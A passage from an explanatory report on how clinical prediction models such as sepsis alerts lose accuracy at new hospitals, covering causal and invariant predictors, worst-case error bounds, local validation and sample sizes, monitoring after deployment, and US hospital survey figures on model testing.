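| Version 1: AUROC of 0.63 at Michigan, against 0.76 to 0.83 reported by Epic | Recorded label, including the time of onset | The definitions are known to differ. That this caused most of the gap is inference. |
| Version 1: fall from 0.62 to 0.47 at Michigan without predictions made after the first order | Nowhere, because the setting was the same. At a hospital with other ordering habits, S would point to orders. | The fall is known. That ordering habits explain losses at other hospitals is inference. |
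| Version 1: worse at hospitals with more sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses | Patients' characteristics | The association is known. The cause is inference. |
| Version 1: median warning time of zero in Houston | Patients' characteristics and recorded label | Inference |
| Version 2: AUROC from 0.82 to 0.92 at four health systems | Patients' characteristics, where sepsis begins, and the timing of blood counts | The sites are known to differ in all three. How much each matters is inference. |
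| Version 2: thresholds from 14 to 37 | The same places, and the model itself, because each site fine-tuned its own | Inference |
| Version 2: AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94 at Mass General Brigham | Recorded label | Known, because only the definition changed |
| US model: fall from 0.84 to 0.67 in Berlin | Recorded label, patients' characteristics, and orders | The change of label is known. Its share of the fall, and the role of the other two, are inference. |

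## Predictors built on stable relationships, and bounds on their error

A sepsis model that uses antibiotic orders as an input can fail at hospitals where doctors order antibiotics differently. Developers can try to avoid this by using only relationships that should hold at every hospital, even if the model is then less accurate at the hospital that supplied the data. The idea comes from causal theory. If the same process produces an outcome everywhere, and nothing unrecorded affects both the outcome and its causes, then people with the same values of all the direct causes have the same risk everywhere.

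Researchers call a set of inputs invariant if people with the same values of those inputs have the same risk in the source and the target. The direct causes often form such a set, but a larger one may exist. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of predicting skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms in populations with different skin tones. The two causes are invariant. Skin tone affects one of the symptoms, but if the other is the same in both populations, adding it to the causes gives a larger invariant set that can predict better than the causes alone.

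Researchers can't tell from source data alone, however much they collect, which sets of inputs are invariant in the target, because the target may differ from the sources in a way that the sources don't differ from one another. Every method for finding stable inputs therefore relies on an assumption about the target.

### Three ways to find stable inputs

| Method | What it needs | What it assumes | What it returns |
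|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant causal prediction | Outcome data from several source settings | The outcome's mechanism is the same in all of them and in the target | Some of the direct causes, or nothing |
| Removal with a selection diagram | The diagram, and outcome data from one source | The diagram is right | A list of inputs to keep |
| Invariant risk minimization | Outcome data from several source settings | What is stable across the sources is also stable in the target | A finished model |

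Invariant causal prediction, which Peters and colleagues introduced in 2016, tests every possible set of inputs. A set passes if it has the same relation to the outcome in all the source settings. The method returns only the inputs that belong to every passing set.

Suppose researchers have data on smoking, yellow fingers and lung cancer from several towns, some of which have dye works. Yellow fingers alone fail the test, because stains are a weaker sign of smoking where people work with dyes. Smoking passes, both alone and together with yellow fingers, so the method returns smoking. But if smoking were equally common in every town, cancer would be too, so the empty set would also pass and the method would return nothing. Kostin and colleagues note that in practice the method often returns nothing or only a few of the causes. The number of sets to test also doubles with each added input,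 and exceeds a million with 20.

Subbaswamy and Saria (2018) instead used causal knowledge to remove unstable inputs. With a selection diagram, the analyst keeps a set of inputs that blocks every path from the S nodes to the outcome. If the diagram has no hidden common causes and no S node points to the outcome itself, the analyst can simply drop any input that has an S node and that the outcome directly affects, along with everything downstream of that input, and keep the rest.

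Suppose hospitals differ in their patients' ages and in how readily doctors order antibiotics. The developer of a sepsis model would drop antibiotic orders and the number of doses, but keep lactate and age. Age also has an S node, but it stays because sepsis doesn't affect it. Hidden common causes make the choice harder because there may be many candidate sets of inputs. Kostin and colleagues put the number at up to 2^(d/4) for d inputs, or 1,024 for 40 inputs.

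Neither approach suits images, because a single pixel is not a cause or a symptom of anything. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, trains a model that has two parts. One part turns the inputs into features, and the other predicts the outcome from those features. Training minimizes the total error, on the condition that the same predictor is the best one for those features in every source setting. If one clinic puts ink only on suspicious moles and another puts it on every mole, the best way to predict from the ink differs between them, so the condition favours features that leave the ink out.

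### The worst error compatible with the evidence

These methods select a model, but a hospital also needs to know how large that model's error could be. Sometimes the source data and the diagram don't determine the error in the target. In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) propose calculating the largest error compatible with the data and the diagram.

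In an invented example, a rule flags patients who have at least two of three signs: fever, high lactate and an antibiotic order. The source hospital has 1,000 patients, and the only S node points to antibiotic orders.

| Fever and lactate | Patients with sepsis | Patients without sepsis | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signs | 60 | 20 | Flags everyone |
| One sign | 30 | 180 | Flags those with an order |
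| Neither sign | 10 | 700 | Flags no one |

The rule misses 10 cases and raises 20 false alarms whatever doctors order. The other 210 patients have one sign, so the rule's result depends on the order. If orders mislead the rule for 12 of them at the source, it makes 42 errors in total, or 4.2%. At the target, doctors could follow any ordering pattern, so in the worst case orders would mislead the rule for all 210, and it would make 240 errors, or 24%. A rule that ignores orders and flags only patients with both fever and high lactate would make 60 errors, or 6%, at either hospital.

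Realistic problems have too many possibilities to count by hand. Jalaldoust and colleagues list every way in which a variable can respond to its direct causes. A yes-or-no outcome with one yes-or-no cause has four response patterns: it can always be yes, always be no, match the cause or be its opposite. The frequencies of these patterns in each setting are unknown, but they must reproduce the source data, and they must be the same in source and target for any variable without an S node. A computer then searches the remaining possibilities for the largest error. Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that this error is the tightest bound that the data and diagram allow. For larger problems, they replace the list with neural networks, and the guarantee then holds only as the amount of data grows without limit.

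The paper's main example shows why direct causes are not always the best inputs. An outcome Y depends on ten yes-or-no causes. Y is 1 if an odd number of them are present, except that a hidden factor reverses it in 20% of cases. An input W records the hidden factor almost perfectly in two source settings but no better than chance in the target. Another input, Z, is an effect of Y. In every setting, Z copies Y 90% of the time and W otherwise.

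| Predictor | Error in source 1 | Error in source 2 | Error in target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The ten causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

(The paper's equations imply slightly different figures, such as 2% instead of 4% for the first predictor in source 2, but they put the predictors in the same order.)

Someone who chose a predictor by its accuracy in the sources would pick the one that uses W, which is useless in the target. The causal predictor is stable, but it is always wrong in the 20% of cases where the hidden factor reverses the outcome. Z does nearly as well as possible in every setting, even though it is neither a cause of Y nor the best predictor in the sources. Its error can't exceed 10%, however much W changes, because it copies Y 90% of the time. Relying on this bound requires knowing that Z's mechanism is the same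 in the target.

Jalaldoust and colleagues also search for the predictor with the smallest worst-case error. Their procedure finds the compatible target where the current predictor has the highest error, generates data from that target, and retrains the predictor to limit its error across all the targets generated so far. It repeats these steps until the worst-case error stops rising. In the example above, the resulting predictor used only Z.

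The researchers also tried the procedure on images of handwritten digits, with the task of telling high digits from low ones. They coloured the digits so that colour matched the label in 90% of images in one source and 80% in another, and allowed this relation to change in the target. The worst-case error was about 95% for an ordinary model, 65% for IRM and 25% for the new procedure, which is the lowest possible in this test, while guessing would give 50%. However, only the new procedure had the selection diagram, so it had information about colour that the other methods lacked.

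All of these tests used simulated or artificially altered data. In a hospital, the bound could easily be too wide to help. If the sepsis rule's target hospital might also measure lactate differently, lactate would need an S node too, and the worst-case error would rise from 24% to 100%. Leaving out that S node when the difference is real would understate the worst-case error.

### Tests on real data

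Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested whether causal predictors have an advantage in practice. They took 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from different settings or groups. They then sorted the inputs using published research and a medical practitioner's advice:

- **Causal:** inputs that almost certainly affect the outcome, and that the outcome is unlikely to affect. For diabetes, these were education, sex, marital status and past smoking.
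- **Arguably causal:** the causal inputs, plus others that plausibly affect the outcome, even if the outcome may also affect them. Obesity belongs here, because it raises the risk of diabetes but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain.
- **All:** every available input, including consequences of the outcome, such as high blood pressure in the diabetes data.

The main comparison covered about 42,000 trained models. In all 16 tasks, models that used every input were the most accurate in both the source and the new setting, within the margin of error. In seven tasks, their accuracy also dropped significantly less between settings than the causal models' accuracy did. The causal models had a smaller drop in only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, where they simply predicted the more common outcome. In the five tasks with known consequences of the outcome, adding those consequences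 to the causal inputs improved accuracy in the new setting.

Causal methods did not help either. In the eight tasks with enough source settings to use them, IRM and four similar methods never improved on ordinary models that used the arguably causal inputs. Invariant causal prediction found causes in only one of six tasks. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, which supplied most of the tasks, had found that robustness methods can reduce the drop in accuracy between settings, but that they also lower accuracy in the source setting.

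These results are strong evidence against selecting only the clearest causes, but weaker evidence against leaving out a few unstable inputs. The causal lists were often very short, with five of 7,491 inputs for the two intensive-care tasks. For sepsis, 39 of the 40 inputs were arguably causal, so that model was almost the same as the full one. However, Nastl and Hardt also tested 500 random sets of inputs per task. Random sets significantly outperformed the full set in only one task, predicting whether students would answer a question correctly. The sets that did so all left out the skill that the question tested, which is clearly a cause.

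Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that many of the supposedly causal inputs were not stable. They looked at three of the tasks in which causal models did worst, using Nastl and Hardt's own measurements of how much each input's relation to the outcome changed. Many of the largest changes were in inputs labelled causal or arguably causal, such as race and place of birth in the income data, while many of the other inputs barely changed. They conclude that the tests did not meet the theory's conditions, because either the labels were wrong or unrecorded factors distorted the relations.

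Nastl and Hardt agree that their results don't contradict the theory, and say its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like theirs. This is still a serious problem for a hospital, which would have to choose causes in much the same way, from published research and expert advice, and could make the same mistakes. Causal relations can also differ between places. Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes may have improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but had much less effect in California.

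*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) explains the results through hidden common causes. For example, a state's economic policies can affect both household income and who receives food stamps. If the policies differ between states, the relation between income and food stamps also differs, even though income affects eligibility. Other inputs that reflect the policies can partly make up for not observing them, whether or not those inputs affect who receives food stamps.

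The researchers measured how much each group of inputs contributed to accuracy in new settings, averaged over several of the same tasks.

| Method | Causal inputs | Arguably causal inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |

For the two ordinary methods, nearly all of the gain came from adding plausible causes. Adding the remaining inputs raised the decision trees' result by 0.3 percentage points and lowered the neural network's by 0.5. IRM might do better than this, because the figures come from untuned, randomly chosen training options. The evidence for the explanation is indirect. Reddy and colleagues found several types of shift at once in the data, which hidden common causes would produce, but so could other differences between settings.

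### How often the relation itself changes

Developers have little reason to look for stable inputs when only the mix of people changes between settings, because a good model stays accurate for each kind of person. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens in five datasets from the US census and traffic records. They compared a model's errors among the kinds of cases that occur in both settings, which separates accuracy lost because the mix of cases changed from accuracy lost because the relation between inputs and outcome changed.

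In 169 pairs of settings, accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. The changed relation accounted for over half of the loss in 87% of these pairs. For example, a model that predicts income lost 10.3 points when the researchers moved it from California to Puerto Rico, and 89% of that loss came from the changed relation. By contrast, the changed relation accounted for only 13% of the 6.4 points that a model of public health insurance coverage lost when they moved it from 2010 to 2017.

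The 87% applies only to pairs with large losses, so it doesn't show how often the relation changes in general. An expanded version of the study, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, revised in 2025), covers eight datasets and 45 methods. It again finds that changes in the relation are the most common kind of shift, and that methods designed for robustness do no better than ordinary ones.

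This makes ordinary models less reliable, but causal models would not necessarily be safer. Liu and colleagues suspect that the relation changes because the data leave out important factors, such as local economic conditions. If those factors also influence the recorded causes, the relation between the causes and the outcome changes too, and a model that uses only those causes also loses accuracy.

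### When stability is worth its cost

In the theory, a predictor based on all the direct causes has the smallest worst-case error if the other settings can change the inputs by any amount but don't change how the outcome is produced from its causes. Nastl and Hardt instead measured accuracy under the changes that actually occurred between their settings. Leaving out an unstable input protects against large changes in its relation to the outcome, but discards useful information when those changes are small.

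A simulation by Machlanski and colleagues lets us calculate how large a change has to be. In a version with just two inputs, the outcome is

y = ax + sbr + noise

Here x is the causal input, r is the other input, and s is 1 in the training data. Suppose r and the noise each have a variance of 1, and r is unrelated to x. With plenty of training data, the average squared error in the new setting is 1 + s²b² for a model that leaves r out, and 1 + (1 − s)²b² for a model that uses both inputs.

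| Relation between r and the outcome in the new setting | Error without r | Error with r |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (s = 1) | 1 + b² | 1 |
| Half as strong (s = 0.5) | 1 + 0.25b² | 1 + 0.25b² |
| Gone (s = 0) | 1 | 1 + b² |
| Reversed (s = −1) | 1 + b² | 1 + 4b² |

Leaving r out therefore helps only if its relation to the outcome reverses or loses more than half its strength. In the sepsis example, the rule that uses antibiotic orders makes 30 errors plus one for each misleading order, while the stable rule, which ignores orders, makes 60. At the source, 12 of the 210 patients have misleading orders, so the stable rule becomes the better choice only if that number rises above 30.

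Developers can also choose a method in between, anchor regression, which keeps all the inputs but penalizes a model whose predictions are too high on average in some source settings and too low in others. A single number, γ, sets the strength of the penalty, and a value of 1 gives ordinary regression. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, tested this method and a decision-tree version using data from 400,000 patients in nine intensive-care databases from three continents.

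When the tree-based version predicted a blood marker of kidney function a day ahead, the penalty reduced the squared error by about 1% at four of the targets. At a children's hospital in China, the target least like the sources, it reduced the error by about 3%. These gains are small, but at some targets a hospital training its own model would have needed about twice as many patients to match them. The gains also depend on choosing γ well. Tests on the source databases usually gave values between 1 and 4, which were too low for the most unusual targets. At the children's hospital, a model trained on fewer than 100 local patients did as well as the models trained elsewhere, including those with the penalty.

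Kostin and colleagues calculate how many local patients with known outcomes a hospital needs to choose between candidate models, each trained elsewhere on a different set of inputs. For linear models, the number is roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of candidates, divided by the gap in error between the best candidate and the others. Leaving out a constant factor, choosing among 16 candidates takes about 28 patients if the gap in squared error is 0.1, and about 280 if it is 0.01. With many fewer patients, no method can reliably pick the best candidate. Large shifts tend to produce large gaps, so a hospital needs fewer local patients to recognise a stable model when the shift is large, which is also when a stable model helps most.

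## Validating a model at each site

A hospital has to test even a carefully chosen model on its own patients. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that this should become the standard test. Each site would validate a model on its own data before using it, then repeat the test for as long as the model was in use.

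### The case for local validation

In principle, researchers develop a model, validate it externally and then study its effects in practice. Youssef and colleagues point out that researchers rarely reach the last stage, so external validation has become the final test. They consider this a poor test, because researchers often use whatever dataset is available and vendors then sell the model to hospitals unlike any in the test. The problem is worse when the inputs reflect how a hospital runs. Youssef and colleagues would want an explanation if a model for predicting readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. They see Epic's decision to tune its sepsis model to each hospital as tacit acceptance of their view.

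*The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning in health care* (Futoma, Simons and colleagues, 2020) makes a related argument with an invented example. Hospital A builds a model that finds patients likely to catch a contagious infection, and uses it to prevent outbreaks. Hospital B adopts the model and gets poor results because it lacks A's programme to control antibiotic use. The failure at B gives A no reason to stop using the model, but A does need to know why the model works so that it can update the model if the antibiotic programme ends.

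*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of one COVID-19 mortality model on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The model's average AUROC was 0.77, but the 95% prediction interval for a new group ran from 0.63 to 0.87. The interval for the ratio of observed to predicted deaths ran from 0.23 to 1.89, so a new hospital might see anywhere from about a quarter of the predicted deaths to almost twice as many.

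A model's risk estimates can also become less accurate over time. EuroSCORE predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. In Britain and Ireland in 2001, it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Its AUROC showed no steady decline, so a hospital that tracked only AUROC would have missed the change.

### Why external validation still matters

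The COVID-19 figures also support the main reply to Youssef and colleagues. A local test shows how a model performs at one hospital, but it took tests at many places to show how widely the results vary. Van Calster and colleagues therefore recommend both more external validation and a local study before each hospital starts using a model. Futoma and colleagues accept that only data from several centres can show whether a model generalises to a new institution. In *From bedside to bench*, Si, Collins and colleagues (2026) call external validation essential for any tool meant for use outside the place that developed it, though they agree that no tool is ever fully validated.

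Hospitals also need evidence before they install a model, since they can't run every sepsis model on the market for months to see which is best. *Beyond AUC*, a guide for cancer doctors, advises that models generally be validated externally before broad use. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) offers a way to choose between existing models using only summary data, which could help a hospital draw up a shortlist.

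Buyers often have little evidence of how a model performs outside the institution where it was developed. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (Lee, In and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 publications on models that predict lung and breathing problems around surgery, and only nine reported a test at another institution. *Research inefficiencies in external validation studies of the Framingham Wilson coronary heart disease risk rule* found that additional validations of this well-known rule did not always strengthen the evidence that it generalises. Some researchers responded to poor results by creating a new rule when they could have updated the old one.

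The arguments for local validation show that external validation should not be the last test before a model is used, but they don't show that hospitals could skip it.

### A local validation, step by step

1. Fix the use and the outcome. The hospital decides who will see the prediction, what they will do about it and how soon. Si and colleagues want developers to settle these questions before they build a model, and a buyer can ask them too. The hospital also writes down what counts as a case and which predictions count, because with sepsis these choices can change the AUROC about as much as a move to another hospital.
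2. Run the model on past records, then in silent mode, where the software stores its predictions without showing them to staff. The silent run matters because past records may contain results that staff entered too late for a live model to use. A hospital without suitable past records can start with the silent run.
3. Measure discrimination, calibration and, at the threshold staff would use, the PPV and the number of alerts per day.
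4. Recalibrate or retrain the model if necessary, then test the new version on patients whose data played no part in the change.
5. Pilot the alerts on some wards and compare them with others.
6. Monitor the model, and repeat the earlier steps after any large change in patients, equipment, treatment or software.

Recalibration can correct two common faults. Predicted risks may be too high or too low on average, and they may be too extreme, so that high risks are too high and low risks too low. A hospital can correct both using two numbers that it estimates from its own data:

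new odds = a × (old odds)ᵇ

If the model is well calibrated, a and b are both 1. b is called the calibration slope, and it averaged 0.50 for the COVID-19 model. If a is 1, a slope of 0.5 means taking the square root of the predicted odds, so a predicted risk of 90% (odds of 9) becomes 75% (odds of 3), and 10% becomes 25%.

Like the correction for prevalence, this can't improve a poor AUROC. Before retraining, the hospital should check whether its patients are more alike than those at the source. When researchers tested 104 cardiovascular models on new data, the median AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64. Van Calster and colleagues attribute about a third of that fall to the patients being more alike. *Beyond AUC* recommends looking for the causes of the rest by comparing the two groups' measurements, treatments, outcome definitions and missing data.

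Youssef and colleagues list usefulness among the things local validation can assess, but only the pilot can assess it, because nobody acts on the predictions during the silent run.

### How many cases a site needs

A common rule of thumb is to validate a model on at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) recommends at least 100 cases, and ideally 200 or more, based on repeated samples of different sizes from a large dataset. If 3% of encounters involve sepsis, a site needs about 3,300 encounters (100/0.03) to get 100 cases.

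Newer methods start from how precise the answer has to be. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models*, set out the formulas behind one such method, developed by Riley and colleagues. For the ratio of observed to predicted cases (O/E), the standard error on a logarithmic scale is

√[(1 − φ)/(Nφ)]

where φ is the share of patients with the outcome and N is the number of patients. The table applies this formula and similar ones to an alert with an AUROC of 0.80, a sensitivity of 60%, a PPV of 20% and predicted risks that are right on average. It shows the 95% interval that the hospital could expect around each result.

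| Sepsis cases | Encounters at 3% incidence | AUROC | O/E | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,300 | 0.76 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 1.21 | 50% to 70% | 15% to 25% |
| 200 | 6,700 | 0.77 to 0.83 | 0.87 to 1.15 | 53% to 67% | 17% to 23% |
| 373 | 12,400 | 0.78 to 0.82 | 0.90 to 1.11 | 55% to 65% | 18% to 22% |

With 100 cases, the hospital would learn roughly how well the model ranks patients, but it couldn't rule out that actual risks were 18% lower or 21% higher than predicted. The last row shows the sample size needed to narrow the O/E interval to a width of 0.2. Rarer outcomes need more patients. For deaths after ovarian cancer surgery, which have an incidence of 2%, *P-POSSUM Falls Short* calculates that the same target requires 18,839 patients.

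The calibration slope can need the most data. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a model that predicts deterioration in COVID-19 patients, 43% of whom deteriorate. Estimating the AUROC with reasonable precision requires 149 cases, while the slope requires 408 cases among 949 patients. The 100-case rule would require only 233 patients. In simulated studies of that size, the observed risk for a given prediction varied by 20 to 25 percentage points from one study to the next, even though the model was perfectly calibrated. *External validation of clinical prediction models* (Snell, Archer and colleagues, 2021), an earlier simulation study, also found that precise estimates of calibration often need more than 200 cases.

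These calculations require the hospital to guess the model's accuracy and the spread of its predicted risks at the new site, both of which it is trying to find out. Riley and colleagues suggest starting from the figures in the development study. They add that a small pilot sample can improve the guesses and that its patients can count towards the final total. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues give each guess a range and include that uncertainty in the calculation.

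They also suggest asking whether more data would change the decision to use the model. Suppose staff would accept up to nine false alarms for each true one, which means a PPV of at least 10%. With 100 cases, the interval for the PPV runs from 15% to 25%, so the alert already passes and the hospital would gain little by waiting for more data. In their case study, also on COVID-19, this approach needed considerably fewer patients than precise calibration.

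Local validation is hardest at small hospitals. A hospital with 20,000 encounters a year would see 100 sepsis cases in two months and 373 in about seven. A hospital with 2,000 encounters a year would need 20 months to see 100 cases and six years to see 373, and by then the model or the patients might have changed. Youssef and colleagues argue that even a little local data can help to adapt a model, but the adjustment can easily be wrong. With 20 cases, the interval for a true O/E of 1 runs from 0.65 to 1.54, so recalibration could make a model worse when it needed no adjustment. Small hospitals could pool their records to get enough cases, though the pooled result would hide any differences between them.

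### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Sometimes a site has its patients' inputs but not their outcomes, for example because the outcome takes years to appear. *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy at such a site. The method works because models make larger errors for some kinds of patient than for others, and the inputs show which kinds the site has.

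One measure of error is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted risk and the outcome, which counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model scores 0.05 for patients under 65 and 0.15 for older patients. At the source, 80% of patients are under 65, so the overall score is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.07. At the target only 40% are, so the estimate is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.11. In symbols,

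error in the target = Σₓ (source error at x) × P*(x)

This has the same form as the transport formula for an effect, and the analyst can use the same kind of weights when there are many inputs. Estimating these weights requires combining individual records from both places, which may require the vendor's cooperation.

The method assumes overlap and that people with the same inputs have the same distribution of outcomes in both settings. The prediction model doesn't have to be correct. In a simulation with a numerical outcome, the true average squared error in the target was 45.8. The weighted estimate was also 45.8, while the estimate from the source data alone was 22.5. For a model with a deliberately wrong shape, the true error was 66.3, and the weighted estimate matched it.

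Other researchers have extended the idea to more measures of accuracy. *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (2024) combines several source datasets to estimate sensitivity, specificity and AUROC at a site without outcome data. *Semi-supervised Transfer Learning for Evaluation of Model Classification Performance* (2022) warns that weighting can perform poorly when the weights are badly estimated.

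An analyst can use the same weights to refit the model for the target, but this doesn't always help. In the simulation, refitting reduced the wrong model's error from 66.3 to 58.0 but slightly increased the right model's error. *Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning* (2025) also used real data to predict students' maths scores, and an unweighted model beat every weighted version.

The estimate of accuracy fails if either assumption is false. The site can partly check for a gap in overlap by looking for patients unlike any in the source. A change in the relation between inputs and outcomes is harder to detect, because testing for it requires local outcomes. *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) analyses Alzheimer's data in which such a change was the main problem and differences in the mix of patients mattered less.

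Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, measured how much such a change could matter. They built a model of death within ten years of heart surgery using patients who had declined to join a trial, then estimated its accuracy for patients who had joined, without using the latter group's outcomes. The two groups had almost the same average age and heart function. The researchers let the odds of death for given inputs differ between the groups by a factor of about 0.4 to 3.5, a range chosen to keep mortality in the target group between half and twice the source group's 18.6%. The estimated Brier score then ranged from 0.11 to 0.27. A hospital that knows its overall death rate can narrow this range considerably, even without individual outcomes.

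An overall rate can also put limits on a PPV. For the Alzheimer's marker described earlier, the two simple methods gave 30% and 43%, and the true figure was 40%. Sadatsafavi and colleagues' published code includes a third method, which assumes that the odds of every contributing cause rise by the same factor and gives about 38%. All three estimates are above 25%, so a clinic that would act on any risk above that level doesn't need to know which assumption is right.

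Some outcomes are missing because nobody ordered the test that would have revealed them. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) took a model from one American hospital and estimated its error at three others, adjusting for both patient mix and who gets tested. For two outcomes at one hospital, adjusting only for patient mix made the estimate look more certain than adjusting for both. Nobody knows what the missing tests would have found, so these data can't show which estimate was closer to the truth.

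### Monitoring after the alerts go live

Once staff act on a model's predictions, outcomes no longer show how accurate those predictions were. Suppose an alert flags 200 patients, 60 of whom would deteriorate without extra care, so the true PPV is 30%. If staff act on 120 of the alerts and prevent half of the deteriorations among those patients, about 40 of the 200 deteriorate, and the PPV appears to be about 20%. It would appear even lower if staff prevented more deteriorations.

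Recalibrating on these data would be dangerous. The recalibrated model would give such patients a 20% risk, and if the alert threshold were 25%, they would no longer trigger alerts. Staff would stop giving them the extra care, and more of them would deteriorate.

The error can also go the other way, raising the apparent PPV even if the model has not improved. If alerts prompt staff to order the tests and antibiotics that define a sepsis case, more of the flagged patients will count as cases. Van Calster and colleagues add that staff may record the inputs more carefully once a model uses them, which can make its predictions less accurate if it was trained on the sloppier records.

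The most direct remedy is to withhold alerts from a small, randomly chosen group and measure accuracy there. Staff may reasonably object if they believe the alerts save lives. Hospitals can instead introduce the alerts ward by ward, in random order, which gives the same information until every ward has them.

Another remedy is to estimate what would have happened without the alerts, an approach that *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (2023) covers. In the example, suppose 80 of the 200 flagged patients look ill and have a 45% risk, while the other 120 look well and have a 20% risk. Staff act on the alerts for 60 patients in each group.

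| | Flagged | No action taken | Deteriorated without action | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks ill | 80 | 20 | 9 | 4 | 36 |
| Looks well | 120 | 60 | 12 | 2 | 24 |

Among the 80 patients for whom staff took no action, 21 deteriorated, or 26%. That is too low an estimate of the risk without action, because staff tended to act on the sicker patients. Grouping the 80 by how ill they looked and weighting each group back to its full size gives 60 out of 200, the true 30%. The method requires a record of whatever guided the staff's decisions. It also fails if staff act on every patient who looks ill, because then nobody is left to represent that group.

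A hospital can also monitor data that the alerts are unlikely to affect, such as patients' ages and their first blood results on arrival. If these drift from what they were during the silent run, the hospital should investigate, although the model may still be as accurate as before.

### Matching the data to the suspected difference

Youssef and colleagues propose the same procedure for every site. Researchers can use a selection diagram to decide which parts of it matter most at a given site, because the data a site needs depend on which variables S points to.

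| Suspected difference | Where S points | What the site needs | How it uses the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients are older or sicker, but the risk for given inputs is the same | Measured inputs | Input data, and individual records from the source | Weight the source's errors to match its own patients |
| The disease is more common but looks the same | The disease, which causes the inputs | Local prevalence | Correct the odds |
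| A scanner or laboratory gives different readings | The readings | Input data from both machines for comparable patients | Convert the readings or change the threshold |
| Doctors order tests or drugs at a different stage | Orders | Outcome data, with the times of orders | Measure accuracy before the first order, and retrain if it is poor |
| The hospitals define a case differently | Recorded label | Outcome data, including the details behind each label | Apply one definition to both hospitals |
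| An unrecorded factor changes the risk | The outcome | Outcome data | Recalibrate or retrain |
| Staff respond more slowly or ignore alerts | Response to the alert | A pilot | Measure how quickly treatment starts, with and without alerts |

The first three rows take the least work, but they depend on the hospital having found the only important difference, which it can't confirm from input data. Even a modest sample of local outcomes could expose a large mistake. If a hospital corrected its predictions for a higher prevalence and then saw half as many cases as predicted, it would know the first explanation was wrong or incomplete. The last row needs a pilot however accurate the model is, because there are no responses to measure in a silent run.

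## What hospitals check and what the rules require

Most hospitals don't publish their validation results, so the main evidence on how many of them test their models comes from surveys. The American Hospital Association surveys US hospitals about their information technology every year. Nong and colleagues (2025, *Health Affairs*) analysed the 2023 answers and found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% tested the models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% tested them for bias (summarised in McDill, 2025, *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy*). A model is biased if, for example, it raises more false alarms for patients of one race than another.

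*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) compares hospitals' answers from 2023 and 2024. By 2024, 71% of hospitals had predictive AI built into their health record software. The table covers only hospitals that used predictive AI.

| Tested on the hospital's or health system's own data | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
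| Accuracy, at least a few models | 80% | 82% |
| Accuracy, all or most models | 63% | 71% |
| Bias, at least a few models | 73% | 74% |
| Bias, all or most models | 44% | 57% |
| Monitoring after introduction, at least a few models | Not asked | 79% |
| Monitoring after introduction, all or most models | Not asked | 58% |

Nong and colleagues' figures are close to those for "all or most models", so they probably exclude hospitals that tested only some of their models. In 2024, another 15% of hospitals did not know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy, leaving about 3% that said they had tested none.

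Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) found in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* that 47% of hospitals with predictive models in 2024 tested most or all of them for accuracy and bias and also monitored them. Another 33% did none of these three checks for most of their models, and 28% of that group were already using generative AI.

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026), the newest survey, reports that 69% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2025 and 77% used generative AI. It doesn't cover local testing, so it doesn't update the figures above.

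### Which hospitals do not test

The largest gap is between independent hospitals and those in a multi-hospital system. These are Chang and colleagues' figures for 2024, and the last two columns cover only hospitals that used predictive AI.

| Type of hospital | Uses predictive AI | Tests all or most models for accuracy | Tests all or most models for bias |
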